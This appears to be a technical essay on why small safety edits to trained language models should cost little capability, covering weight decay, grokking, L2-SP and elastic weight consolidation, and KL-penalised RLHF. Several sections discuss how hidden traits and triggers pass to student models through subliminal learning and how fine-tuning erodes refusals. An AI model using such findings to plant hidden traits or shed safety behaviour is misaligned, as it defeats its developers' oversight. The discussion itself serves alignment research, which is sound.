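# Small safety changes in AI alignment: first-order benefit, second-order cost

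## The argument and the conditions it needs

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it consists of small changes to a model that is already capable. Developers train the model a little further on examples of refusing harmful requests, add a vector to its internal activity while it runs, or edit a few of its weights. An argument from elementary calculus supports the hope that such changes reduce capability almost not at all. After training, a model is near an optimum for capability, where the rate of change is close to zero, so a change of size ε lowers capability by only about ε². Nobody has optimised the model for safety to the same degree, so safety still improves in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.01, the safety gain is proportional to 0.01, while the capability loss is proportional to about 0.0001.

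The calculus is right, but whether a particular model meets its conditions is an empirical question, and the answer varies by method.

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it, and current models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model does on its training examples. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and training uses it to take many small steps downhill. A setting of the parameters where every slope is zero is called a stationary point, and the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss is always one.

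### The calculation

Take a trained model and move it a distance ε in some fixed direction. Near its starting point, any smooth function equals a constant, plus a term in ε, plus a term in ε², plus smaller terms; this is its Taylor expansion. Safety has a slope g in the chosen direction, so the benefit is about gε, a first-order effect, which means one that grows in proportion to ε. Capability has no slope at the start. Its term in ε vanishes, and the cost begins with ½hε², a second-order effect, where h is the curvature: how fast the slope changes along the direction. The net gain is

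gε − ½hε²

The slope of this expression is g − hε, so the net gain is largest at ε = g/h. At that size the benefit is g²/h and the cost is half that, which leaves a net gain of g²/(2h). The net gain shrinks for larger changes and reaches zero at the break-even size, ε = 2g/h, where the second-order cost equals the first-order benefit.

With g = 0.2 and h = 4 the best size is 0.05 and the break-even size is 0.1:

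| Size ε | Benefit 0.2ε | Cost 2ε² | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The ratio of benefit to cost is the break-even size divided by the size of the change, ε. A change at a tenth of the break-even size has ten times as much benefit as cost, and one at a hundredth has a hundred times as much. Ratios this high hold only for small changes, and at the size with the largest net gain, the lost capability cancels half of the benefit. The changes that lose almost no capability are much smaller than that, and their benefit is proportionally smaller.

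Subtracting the cost from the benefit also requires a common unit. Someone has to decide how many points on a mathematics test a given drop in harmful answers is worth, and that choice affects both g and the break-even size. Safety also has an ε² term, of the same order as the cost. If safety gains slow as the change grows, this term effectively adds to h and makes the break-even size smaller.

In a model with billions of parameters, the direction of a change can easily matter more than its size, because curvature can differ between directions. Along a unit vector u, the curvature is h = uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The slope g is the component of safety's gradient along u. Since the net gain is g²/(2h), a direction with the same slope and a tenth of the curvature allows a change and a net gain that are both ten times as large.

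Neural network researchers used the cost half of this argument decades ago. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to predict how much deleting weights from a network that read handwritten digits would raise its error. They expanded the error in a Taylor series, dropped the gradient term, assuming that training had converged to a minimum, and estimated the effect of each deletion as half the curvature times the square of the weight. The predictions agreed well with measurements for about the first 800 deletions, some 30% of the network's 2,578 free parameters. They then became less accurate, partly because the formula ignored interactions between deleted weights and partly because later deletions removed larger weights, for which the terms beyond ε² start to matter. Setting a weight to zero is not a tiny change, so agreement up to 30% is encouraging, though the network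 was several hundred thousand times smaller than even a small modern language model.

### KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

Much alignment work measures the size of a change by its effect on the model's outputs rather than by how far its weights move. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The developers then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty if its outputs drift from those of the reference policy, the model as it was before this step.

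The usual measure of drift is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is the average of log P − log Q over outcomes drawn from P, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, so it grows with the square of a small change. Strimmer Lab's *Local divergence* derives this by holding one distribution fixed and changing the other's parameters slightly. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the change is zero, so the constant and linear terms of the Taylor expansion vanish, and the first remaining term is half the curvature times the square of the change. For a change δ in many parameters, this term is ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, the Hessian of the KL divergence at the point where the two distributions coincide. Grosse (2013), in *Fisher information*, prefers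 to start from this Hessian rather than the textbook definitions, and notes that swapping P and Q makes no difference to second order.

For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1−θ)), and shifting that probability by a small amount ε produces a divergence of about ε²/(2θ(1−θ)). For a fair coin the Fisher information is 4, the same curvature as in the worked example above. Shifting the probability of heads from 50% to 55% gives a divergence of 0.005 nats by the formula and 0.00503 by exact calculation. When heads is rare, at θ = 0.01, the Fisher information is about 101, so an equally small shift produces about 25 times the divergence.

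KL divergence from the reference policy has one advantage over the loss as a measure. It is flat at the reference policy by definition, wherever training stopped, whereas the loss is flat only if training reached a stationary point. However, it measures how much the model's answers change, not capability, so the answers can improve despite a large divergence or lose something important despite a small one. If the benefit is gε and the divergence is ½hε², the benefit is proportional to the square root of the divergence, which is the form of the square-root law for reward in RLHF.

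### The same argument in economics

Economists have long reasoned this way. The envelope theorem implies that someone who has already chosen the best available action loses nothing to first order by departing from it slightly. In the standard application, a small tax t discourages a number of trades proportional to t, and the average value lost on each is about half of t, so the total loss is a triangle whose area grows with t². Econlib's *deadweight loss from taxes is proportional to the square of the tax* gives a short proof that doubling the rate quadruples the loss. These triangles are named after Arnold Harberger, and *Three Sides of Harberger Triangles* (Hines, 1999) reports that economists very rarely estimated such losses before his papers. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen published the closest parallel to the alignment argument in 1985. They called behaviour near-rational if the person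 or firm loses only a second-order amount by not making the best choice, and they showed that such behaviour can have first-order effects on the whole economy. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* applies the idea to firms that hire and produce more when demand rises. This policy is near-rational for each firm, yet it lets swings in demand change total output, which would stay constant in a fully classical economy. The first-order effect in this literature is often a recession. A second-order loss therefore doesn't imply that a change is good, and a small harmful change to a model reduces capability as little as a small safe one does.

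### Six conditions

The argument can fail in at least six ways. The toy cases below use g = 0.2 and h = 4 unless noted otherwise.

1. Capability is at a stationary point. If it lies on a slope, and the change costs 0.3ε + 2ε² against a benefit of 0.2ε, the change loses at every size. A sharp corner with a cost of 0.3|ε| is no better, even though the corner is a true optimum.
2. Benefit and cost are smooth, with no threshold. If the model refuses a harmful request only once ε passes 0.08, a change of 0.05 costs 0.005 and brings no benefit.
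3. The change is below the break-even size. A change of 0.2 gains 0.04 and loses 0.08.
4. Many small changes do not add up to a large one. Ten changes of 0.01 in the same direction cost 0.02 in all, a hundred times the cost of one.
5. The benefit is real and does not belong only to a proxy. A reward model that favours longer refusals can raise its score by 0.2ε while the harm stays where it was.
6. The test of capability covers the inputs that matter. If half the test questions get worse at a rate of 0.3ε and the other half improve at the same rate, the average is flat, and the people who ask the first half still lose.

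Trained networks often fall slightly short of the first condition. Developers often stop training early on purpose, because a network trained to convergence on limited data may fit quirks of that data. Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann showed in *Early Brain Damage* that the formula of Le Cun and colleagues then misestimates how much removing a weight raises the error, because it leaves out the gradient. They added the gradient and a correction for the training that had not yet happened, then pruned half the weights of small networks on three data sets. Their version had the lowest test error each time, but by small margins, such as 0.2160 against 0.2275 on Boston house prices and 0.0326 against 0.0328 on breast cancer records.

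Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, studied quantization, which is storing weights at lower precision to save memory. They moved Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta, different distances toward a copy with 4-bit weights. The loss rose by 0.1 over the whole distance and by 0.001 over a tenth of it, almost exactly as the square law predicts. Over a hundredth of the distance it rose by 0.000018, nearly twice the prediction. The difference comes from a leftover gradient, which contributes 0.000009 at that distance, about half of the total. At shorter distances the gradient contributes the larger part.

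Hu and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion, that second-order approximations hold only in a very small region around the trained weights. Their estimate of the second-order term, based on a Fisher approximation to the Hessian, was more than a thousand times smaller than the actual rise in loss. But once the gradient term is subtracted, the losses they measured do follow a square law over most of the range, so the error seems to come mainly from the curvature estimate. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to compute a break-even size in advance, because an h that is a thousand times too small gives a break-even size that is a thousand times too large.

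The argument can still hold when there is a leftover slope. If capability falls at a rate s from the start, the net gain becomes (g − s)ε − ½hε² and the best size becomes (g − s)/h. With s = 0.05 in the worked example, the best size drops from 0.05 to 0.0375 and the net gain from 0.005 to about 0.0028. Every small change is a net loss once s reaches g.

Several methods from 2026 try to make the cost second-order without assuming a stationary point. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on safety and reasoning tasks together. In their expansion of the reasoning ability lost in each training step, the leading term depends on the angle between the safety and reasoning gradients. When the two conflict, the cost is first-order, and this is one source of the alignment tax, the capability lost by making a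 model safer. Sun and colleagues therefore subtract from the safety gradient whatever part of it opposes the reasoning gradient, which leaves a second-order cost. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a similar projection, with capability gradients from small reference sets that each cover an ability such as reasoning, coding or truthfulness. Both projections can shrink g, because the part removed may have carried much of the safety benefit. To limit this, Sun and colleagues select the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

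Accumulation is probably the easiest condition to overlook, because each change looks harmless on its own. After a change of size ε, the capability slope is hε instead of zero. In the worked example, the slope reaches 0.2, equal to g, at the best size, where another small step does as much harm as good. Economists see the same effect in taxes, where a small new tax on a market that is already taxed causes a first-order loss. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) measures the effect in heavily quantized language models. The method first applies a repair that assumes a zero gradient, then measures the gradient that remains. The step needed to correct for that gradient is larger than the repair in every layer, and more than ten times larger in most layers.

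The harm from repeated small changes grows faster when the changes share a direction. When Hu and colleagues quantized the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B one at a time, the separate rises in loss summed to about 0.093. Quantizing all the layers at once raised the loss by 0.100, so the effects of changing different layers were nearly additive. Sixteen equal steps in one direction would have raised the loss 256 times as much as a single step. Successive rounds of safety training presumably fall between these two cases, and closer to the second if every round pushes the model toward refusing more.

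Making the change smaller does not help with a mistaken measure of safety. The error analysis in *ASCENT* (2026), a fine-tuning method that predicts changes in safety from an estimated gradient, shows why. The error from ignoring higher-order terms grows with the square of the permitted update, while the benefit and the loss from a wrong gradient are both bounded in proportion to the update. Halving the update therefore halves the higher-order error relative to the benefit, but the loss from a wrong gradient, such as one based on a bad proxy for safety, can remain the same share of the benefit.

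The last condition arises for a similar reason. Training minimises the average loss over many kinds of text, and at that minimum the slopes for each kind cancel out but need not be zero. A model can therefore be at a stationary point for its training loss but not for its loss on French grammar or drug dosages. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) finds that the weights of trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are not at a minimum for the tasks it tests. On any one task, a small safety change may well have a first-order cost, or a first-order gain if it moves the weights in the opposite direction.

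## Weight decay

Weight decay is a routine part of training neural networks. After each training step, the optimiser multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one, so weights shrink unless fitting the training data keeps them large. The argument for small changes is a theorem in linear regression, the simplest setting for weight decay.

### Ridge regression

Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs, and least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared error on the data. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, added a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls them towards zero. They proved that there is always a positive λ that brings the estimated coefficients closer, on average, to the true ones.

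The case of one coefficient shows why. Suppose a single measurement y equals the true value θ plus noise with variance σ². Least squares estimates θ as y, with an expected squared error of σ². Ridge regression estimates it as y/(1+λ). Dividing by 1+λ reduces the variance to σ²/(1+λ)², but it also makes the estimate too small on average, by λθ/(1+λ). The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this bias:

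(σ² + λ²θ²)/(1+λ)²

For small λ, the variance falls by about 2σ²λ and the squared bias rises by about θ²λ², so the benefit is first-order and the cost second-order. The error has slope 2(λθ² − σ²)/(1+λ)³, which is negative until λ reaches σ²/θ², the best penalty. With σ² = 1 and θ² = 4:

| Penalty λ | Variance | Squared bias | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.9803 | 0.0004 | 0.9807 |
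| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The best penalty is 0.25, and the break-even penalty is 2/3. When θ² is no larger than σ², every penalty helps, so there is no break-even penalty.

Least squares minimises the error on the data, so adding a small penalty of strength λ raises that error only in proportion to λ². It does not minimise the variance, so the variance falls roughly in proportion to λ. In the alignment argument, capability corresponds to the error on the data and safety to the variance.

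Hoerl and Kennard showed that, with many coefficients, every penalty below σ² divided by the square of the largest true coefficient (measured after a rotation that makes the inputs uncorrelated) lowers the total error. Nobody knows the true coefficients, so nobody can calculate this limit exactly. The larger they are, the smaller the best penalty, and Hoerl and Kennard accepted that choosing a good one requires some outside bound on the coefficients' size.

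### Flat directions

In a trained network, the effect of decay depends on curvature. Take a direction in which the weights have a component w* at the minimum and the loss has curvature h. Adding a penalty of ½λw² moves the minimum to w*h/(h+λ), so the component shrinks by the fraction λ/(h+λ). With λ = 0.1 and w* = 1:

| Curvature h | Share of the component removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.0005 |
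| 1 | 9% | 0.0041 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.0125 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.0005 |

The loss rises by the same amount in the first and last rows, but the penalty leaves the component in the first row almost intact and removes nearly all of the one in the last. Making λ ten times smaller would make the increase in loss in the first row about a hundred times smaller, as the second-order argument predicts, but the penalty would still remove 91% of the component in the last row.

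The loss rises most in directions with curvature close to λ, by λ/8 times the square of the component. That is a first-order cost. A network with directions at every level of curvature always has some near λ, so its total loss can grow faster than the square law suggests when λ is small. Three training runs give a rough check. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at several strengths of decay. The loss on held-out text was 2.6088 at the usual strength of 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. The increase in decay from 0.1 to 1.0 was 4.5 times the increase from 0.1 to 0.3, and it raised the loss about eight times as much. A first-order cost would have grown 4.5 times and a second-order cost about 20 times. Three points can't settle the matter,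 especially as 0.1 may not be the exact optimum and decay also changes how training proceeds.

Decay removes a flat component slowly. Each step shrinks it by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ, so it falls to 37% of its original size after about 1/(learning rate × λ) steps. At a learning rate of 0.0004, which Han and colleagues used for this size of model, and a decay of 0.1, that takes 25,000 steps. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proved a general version for very small λ. The weights first follow the path they would have taken without decay, until they reach a connected set of points where the loss has no slope. After a time of about 1/λ, they begin to drift along this set towards smaller weights, and a smaller λ delays this drift without reducing how far they move.

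*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model that has three weights and one training example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any three weights that sum to 3 fit the example perfectly, and these solutions form a plane. Under decay, the weights first reach this plane and then move straight to (1, 1, 1), the smallest solution and the only one that adds any three numbers correctly. With λ = 0.01, a model that starts at (3, 0, 0) moves a distance of about 2.4, while half its squared error rises from zero to only 0.00005. The move is an improvement if the developer wants addition, but decay would also have destroyed a model meant to triple the first number and ignore the rest, with the same small increase in error.

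### Layers whose output ignores the scale of their weights

In one kind of flat direction, unlike the others, decay shrinks a layer's weights without removing anything the layer does. Many networks contain normalisation steps, which divide a set of values by their overall size. If a layer's output goes straight into such a step, doubling or halving all of the layer's weights has no effect on the rest of the network.

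The effect appears in later training. Halving the weights of such a layer doubles its gradient. With plain gradient descent, each step is then twice as long and the weights are half as long, so each step rotates the weights by about four times the angle. AdamW, the optimiser used to train most language models, keeps its step length roughly constant, so the angle only about doubles.

Each training step, of length u, is at right angles to the weights and so lengthens them slightly, while decay shortens them. Over a long run these effects balance, and the weights' length r settles where u² = 2ηλr², with η the learning rate and λ the decay. Each step then turns the weights by √(2ηλ) radians. For a learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay of 0.1, this is about half a degree, and quadrupling the decay doubles the angle. The main effect of decay in these layers is therefore to set how fast the network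 learns. A safety behaviour stored there survives the shrinking, but later fine-tuning can overwrite it in fewer steps.

### What decay removes

A network may learn things it does not need for a low training loss, such as memorised private text or a response to a hidden trigger. The hopeful argument for safety is that weight decay should remove them while barely raising that loss. The best-known evidence comes from grokking, in which a small network fits its training data perfectly, fails on new examples for a long time, and then learns to handle them almost perfectly.

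*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The researchers attribute grokking to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorises the training answers and develops quickly. The other computes the sum and develops slowly, but it is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. The training loss pushes both circuits towards greater confidence and weight decay pushes both towards smaller weights, so the efficient circuit grows while the memorising one shrinks.

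A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every extra example, while a circuit that computes the sum does not. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorising would be more efficient below some critical number of examples. They tested this by further training networks that had already learned to add, using a small part of the same data. Below the critical number, accuracy on new examples fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The amount of data determined which circuit survived, and both the critical number and the final result were the same for every strength of decay they tried. A developer who halves λ therefore can't assume that its effect will shrink in proportion.

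Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, and that their account needs two distinct groups of circuits. Language models have many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves that AdamW and three other common optimisers all shrink weights in the way the account requires, but it does not extend the account to models like these. Even where the theory holds, it concerns only the efficiency of circuits, and efficient circuits are not necessarily safe.

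Parts of a model that have little effect on the average loss can still be useful. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed the low-curvature components of trained models directly. The models recited much less memorised text, but they got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. If a direction in the weights matters for only one example in 100,000, averaging divides that example's curvature by 100,000, so the direction looks flat whether it stores a stranger's phone number or the date of a battle. A direction that helps the model refuse a rare but dangerous request would look flat too, if few training examples call for that refusal.

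### Decay and hidden traits

A direct test went against the hopeful argument. In subliminal learning, a teacher model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weight decay and similar penalties would block this transfer. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and trained the student with LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix and trains only those two matrices. The rank of the addition is the number of independent directions it can use. With 10,000 sequences and a rank of 128, the student named the cat its favourite animal 0% of the time without weight decay and 78% of the time with it. Those figures come from single runs, but averages over three runs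 with weight decay also showed strong transfer.

The structure of LoRA helps to explain the size of the effect. Suppose one component of the addition has strength s = ab, where a and b come from the two thin matrices. Decay adds a penalty of ½λ(a² + b²). For a given s, the penalty is smallest when a and b are equal, and it is then λs. Because this penalty is proportional to s, decay removes a component entirely if strengthening it from zero lowers the loss at a rate below λ. Decay should therefore leave a few strong components and remove many weak ones, and Feng and colleagues observed this. The share of the student's total change (measured by squared size) in the strongest direction of each matrix rose from 15% to 87%. With those directions alone, the student named the cat in 72% of answers.

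Feng and colleagues suggest that the hidden preference is a simple change to the student, which penalties favour over a more complicated fit to the numbers. This resembles grokking, except that the simple solution is an unwanted trait instead of the rule for addition. The result is a limited guide to ordinary training because the researchers tried decay strengths from 10 to 1,000, far above the usual 0.1, and reported the one that transferred the trait most strongly. A liking for cats is also much simpler than a disposition to deceive. The researchers did test two more complex traits, but they varied the LoRA rank instead of the decay. Skill at counting letters transferred about equally well at ranks from 1 to 128. A habit of answering in French whenever a question contains a woman's name transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and not at all when they trained every weight, so complex traits may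 also respond differently to decay.

### Loss of safety behaviour

Decay can also erase behaviour that developers want to keep. If refusals depend on a component of the weights that doesn't affect the loss on the fine-tuning data, no gradient opposes its decay. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, a thousand steps remove 0.1% of the component, and removing 63% takes a million. Fine-tuning on harmless data does weaken safety, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) notes for mathematics problems, but in short runs at these settings the training gradients probably cause nearly all of the damage.

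Weight decay matters more in long runs at higher learning rates. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) put test questions into the training data of a small language model, some of them 144 times, and then continued training on fresh text with four strengths of decay. The model forgot the questions sooner when decay was stronger. Tracking the forgetting took 62,500 steps at a decay of 0.1, but only 120 in the fastest case. The model always forgot faster than the shrinking of old updates alone would predict, and it also forgot without decay.

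Bordt and colleagues estimate from published training settings that the updates from the first 40% of training had faded almost completely from the final weights of OLMo-7B, an open model. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, they estimate the same for the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. Developers usually do safety training last, which protects it from this fading unless someone continues training for a long time afterwards. Refusals may fade at a different rate from test questions.

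Few published studies vary only the weight decay during fine-tuning and then measure refusals. Safety researchers more often vary other settings. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), for example, reports on the learning rate, the number of examples and the batch size, and finds more harmful answers at learning rates above 0.00005.

In the closest study, Han and colleagues varied weight decay in the original training rather than in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the resulting models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then scored the models' answers to 100 harmful requests. Models trained with stronger decay generally learned the safety task better, as they did reasoning and language tasks. That is encouraging for a developer who adds safety training, but such models may also unlearn refusals more easily.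 Han and colleagues found that models that adapted better sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities, although they measured this on language and common-sense tests, not on refusals.

### Decay towards the starting weights

One remedy, L2-SP, changes the point towards which the weights decay. It penalises their squared distance from their values at the start of fine-tuning, ½λ(w − w₀)², instead of their squared size. In a flat direction, ordinary decay takes a component to zero, while L2-SP leaves it at w₀. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) found L2-SP much more effective than the ordinary penalty for fine-tuning in image recognition.

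Penalising all changes from the old weights equally also limits changes that the new task needs. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) therefore applies a strong penalty only to layers whose changes do not consistently lower the loss. Elastic weight consolidation, introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), penalises changes to a weight more strongly when the old task depends more on that weight. The penalty is ½λΣFᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)², where Fᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. If developers compute F on safety prompts, the penalty is roughly λ times the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to those prompts. This approximation ignores interactions between weights and holds only for small changes. The penalty also does not protect behaviour that the chosen prompts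 do not elicit.

In a replication on handwritten digits, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that elastic weight consolidation greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed new learning. In the 2018 work on L2-SP, Fisher weighting did not improve accuracy on the new task. The two results are compatible, because accuracy on the new task does not measure how much of the old one the model retains.

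There is some evidence that such anchors protect safety. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, anchored language models at their safety-trained weights and fine-tuned them on mathematics, sentiment classification and code. With elastic weight consolidation, as with several other methods, the models complied with fewer harmful requests than after plain fine-tuning. The best method constrained behaviour instead of weights, by training the model to keep reproducing its original outputs on some stored safety prompts. *AsFT* (2025) penalises only changes in selected directions, and reduced harmful answers without losing accuracy on the new task for values of λ from 0.1 to 10. This wide range makes λ much easier to choose than the best ridge penalty. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless argues that constraining weights alone is not enough,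 and also constrains the model's internal activity.

An anchor also preserves any faults in the starting model, including hidden ones that ordinary decay might have removed, and it doesn't reliably prevent new ones. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues trained every weight of a student model on answers to ordinary instructions from a teacher model that favoured Catholicism, after filtering out answers that mentioned Catholicism. L2-SP raised the share of the student's answers that favoured Catholicism from 14% to 21%.

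## Reward gained per unit of KL divergence in RLHF

L2-SP and elastic weight consolidation keep a model's weights close to their starting values. RLHF usually does something similar for the model's outputs, by training the model, called the policy, to maximise its average reward minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. If the argument for small changes holds, the reward should rise in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

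In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and plotted each one's reward against √KL during training. The curves were roughly straight for much of training. For models trained with the same reward model, they were also roughly parallel, so a small model's slope might predict how much reward a larger one will gain.

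Bai and colleagues explain the square-root law by the effect of small changes to the starting policy. Nobody had optimised that policy for reward, so a small change should alter the reward in proportion to the change's size, while the KL divergence grows with the square of its size. Because the law held in practice, they inferred that most of RLHF training stays in the range where these approximations are good.

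The KL penalty that Bai and colleagues used was too weak to explain why the model changed so little. They set β to 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the reward. On their scale, when one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, there is a 52.5% chance that people prefer it. They say the penalty might have been wholly unnecessary.

A divergence near 100 nats is also hard to call small, because it makes a typical response about 10⁴³ times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. Over a response of 200 tokens, that is half a nat per token, which makes each token about 1.6 times as likely. The reward model scores whole responses, for which the change is enormous even though it is moderate for each token.

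### The optimal policy for a given penalty

For each β, one policy maximises the penalised reward exactly. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response y by exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. With β = 1, a response that scores two points more than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it as before. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, derives this from the divergence between any policy π and π\*:

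KL(π‖π\*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − (average reward under π)/β + log Z

Z is the same for every π, so maximising the penalised reward means minimising the divergence from π\*. That divergence is zero when π = π\*.

The square-root law follows when β is large. Let the reward have mean μ and standard deviation σ over the reference policy's responses to one prompt. The factor exp(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β, and reweighting by it raises the average reward by about σ²/β. The divergence is the average of r/β − log Z under the new policy. The average reward is now μ + σ²/β, and log Z is about μ/β + σ²/(2β²), which leaves

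gain ≈ σ²/β and KL ≈ σ²/(2β²), so gain ≈ σ√(2KL)

In the notation of the basic calculation, ε is 1/β, and the slope and the curvature are both σ². The penalty, β times the divergence, cancels half of the gain, as the cost did at the best size of change. The law also implies sharply diminishing returns, with the first nat of divergence raising the reward by 1.41σ and the hundredth by only 0.07σ.

The runs by Bai and colleagues ended far from this optimum. With σ = 1 and β = 0.001, π\* is 500,000 nats from the reference policy by the formula. Their policies were still moving toward π\* when training ended, so the length of training probably limited the divergence more than the penalty did.

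### Why a straight line does not prove a small change

If the reward is normally distributed, the square-root law is exact for any β, not only large β. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) gives another normal density with the same standard deviation σ and a mean that is higher by σ²/β. The divergence between two such densities is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which is σ²/(2β²).

At 100 nats, such a policy would gain 14σ. The reference policy would produce a response that good about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts, but the plot of reward against √KL would still be perfectly straight. A straight line can come from a small change in a fixed direction, or from a huge change when rewards are close to normally distributed. Showing that the change is small therefore requires further evidence, such as a direct measurement of how far the probabilities have moved.

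Other distributions bend the line. Suppose a response earns 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and reweighting raises the share of good responses:

| Share of good responses | Gain | KL (nats) | σ√(2KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.01 | 0.0039 | 0.0088 |
| 1% to 50% | 0.49 | 1.61 | 0.18 |

The reward gain is slightly smaller than the law predicts when good responses are already common, because the reward cannot exceed 1, and larger when they are rare. Raising the share of good responses from 1% to 50% gains 2.7 times as much reward as the law predicts, because the increase also widens the spread of the reward. A safety behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows could become common this quickly, and so could a harmful behaviour if the reward favoured it.

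### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the reward without changing any weights. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The selected responses follow a new distribution, so this too has a KL divergence from the reference policy, and researchers long calculated it as

log n − (n−1)/n

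The formula follows from ranking each response by u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. For a single response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which favours high ranks. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under this density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

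Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence and not always equal to it. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula grows without limit as n increases, and at n = 100 it gives 3.6 nats. It is accurate when the same response is unlikely to come up twice among the n samples, which is usually true of long answers but not of answers to yes-or-no questions. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so for n = 4 and δ = 1/10,000 it is at most 0.0024 nats.

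For a normally distributed reward the formula is exact, and the expected best of n draws can be set against the most that any policy could gain at the same divergence, σ√(2KL):

| n | KL (nats) | Most any policy could gain | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62σ | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

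Best-of-n gets over 90% of the possible gain in every row, with no training. Its drawback is that it must generate n responses for every one the user sees. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching 100 nats would take about 10⁴⁴ responses per prompt. Training can move a policy much further than selection can, which can make the policy better or worse.

Beirami and colleagues also measured success by win rate, the chance that the best of n responses scores higher than a fresh one from the reference policy. The win rate is at most n/(n+1), or 80% for n = 4. They conclude that n below 1,000 is enough for very good trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence.

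### The upper bound and the exact gain

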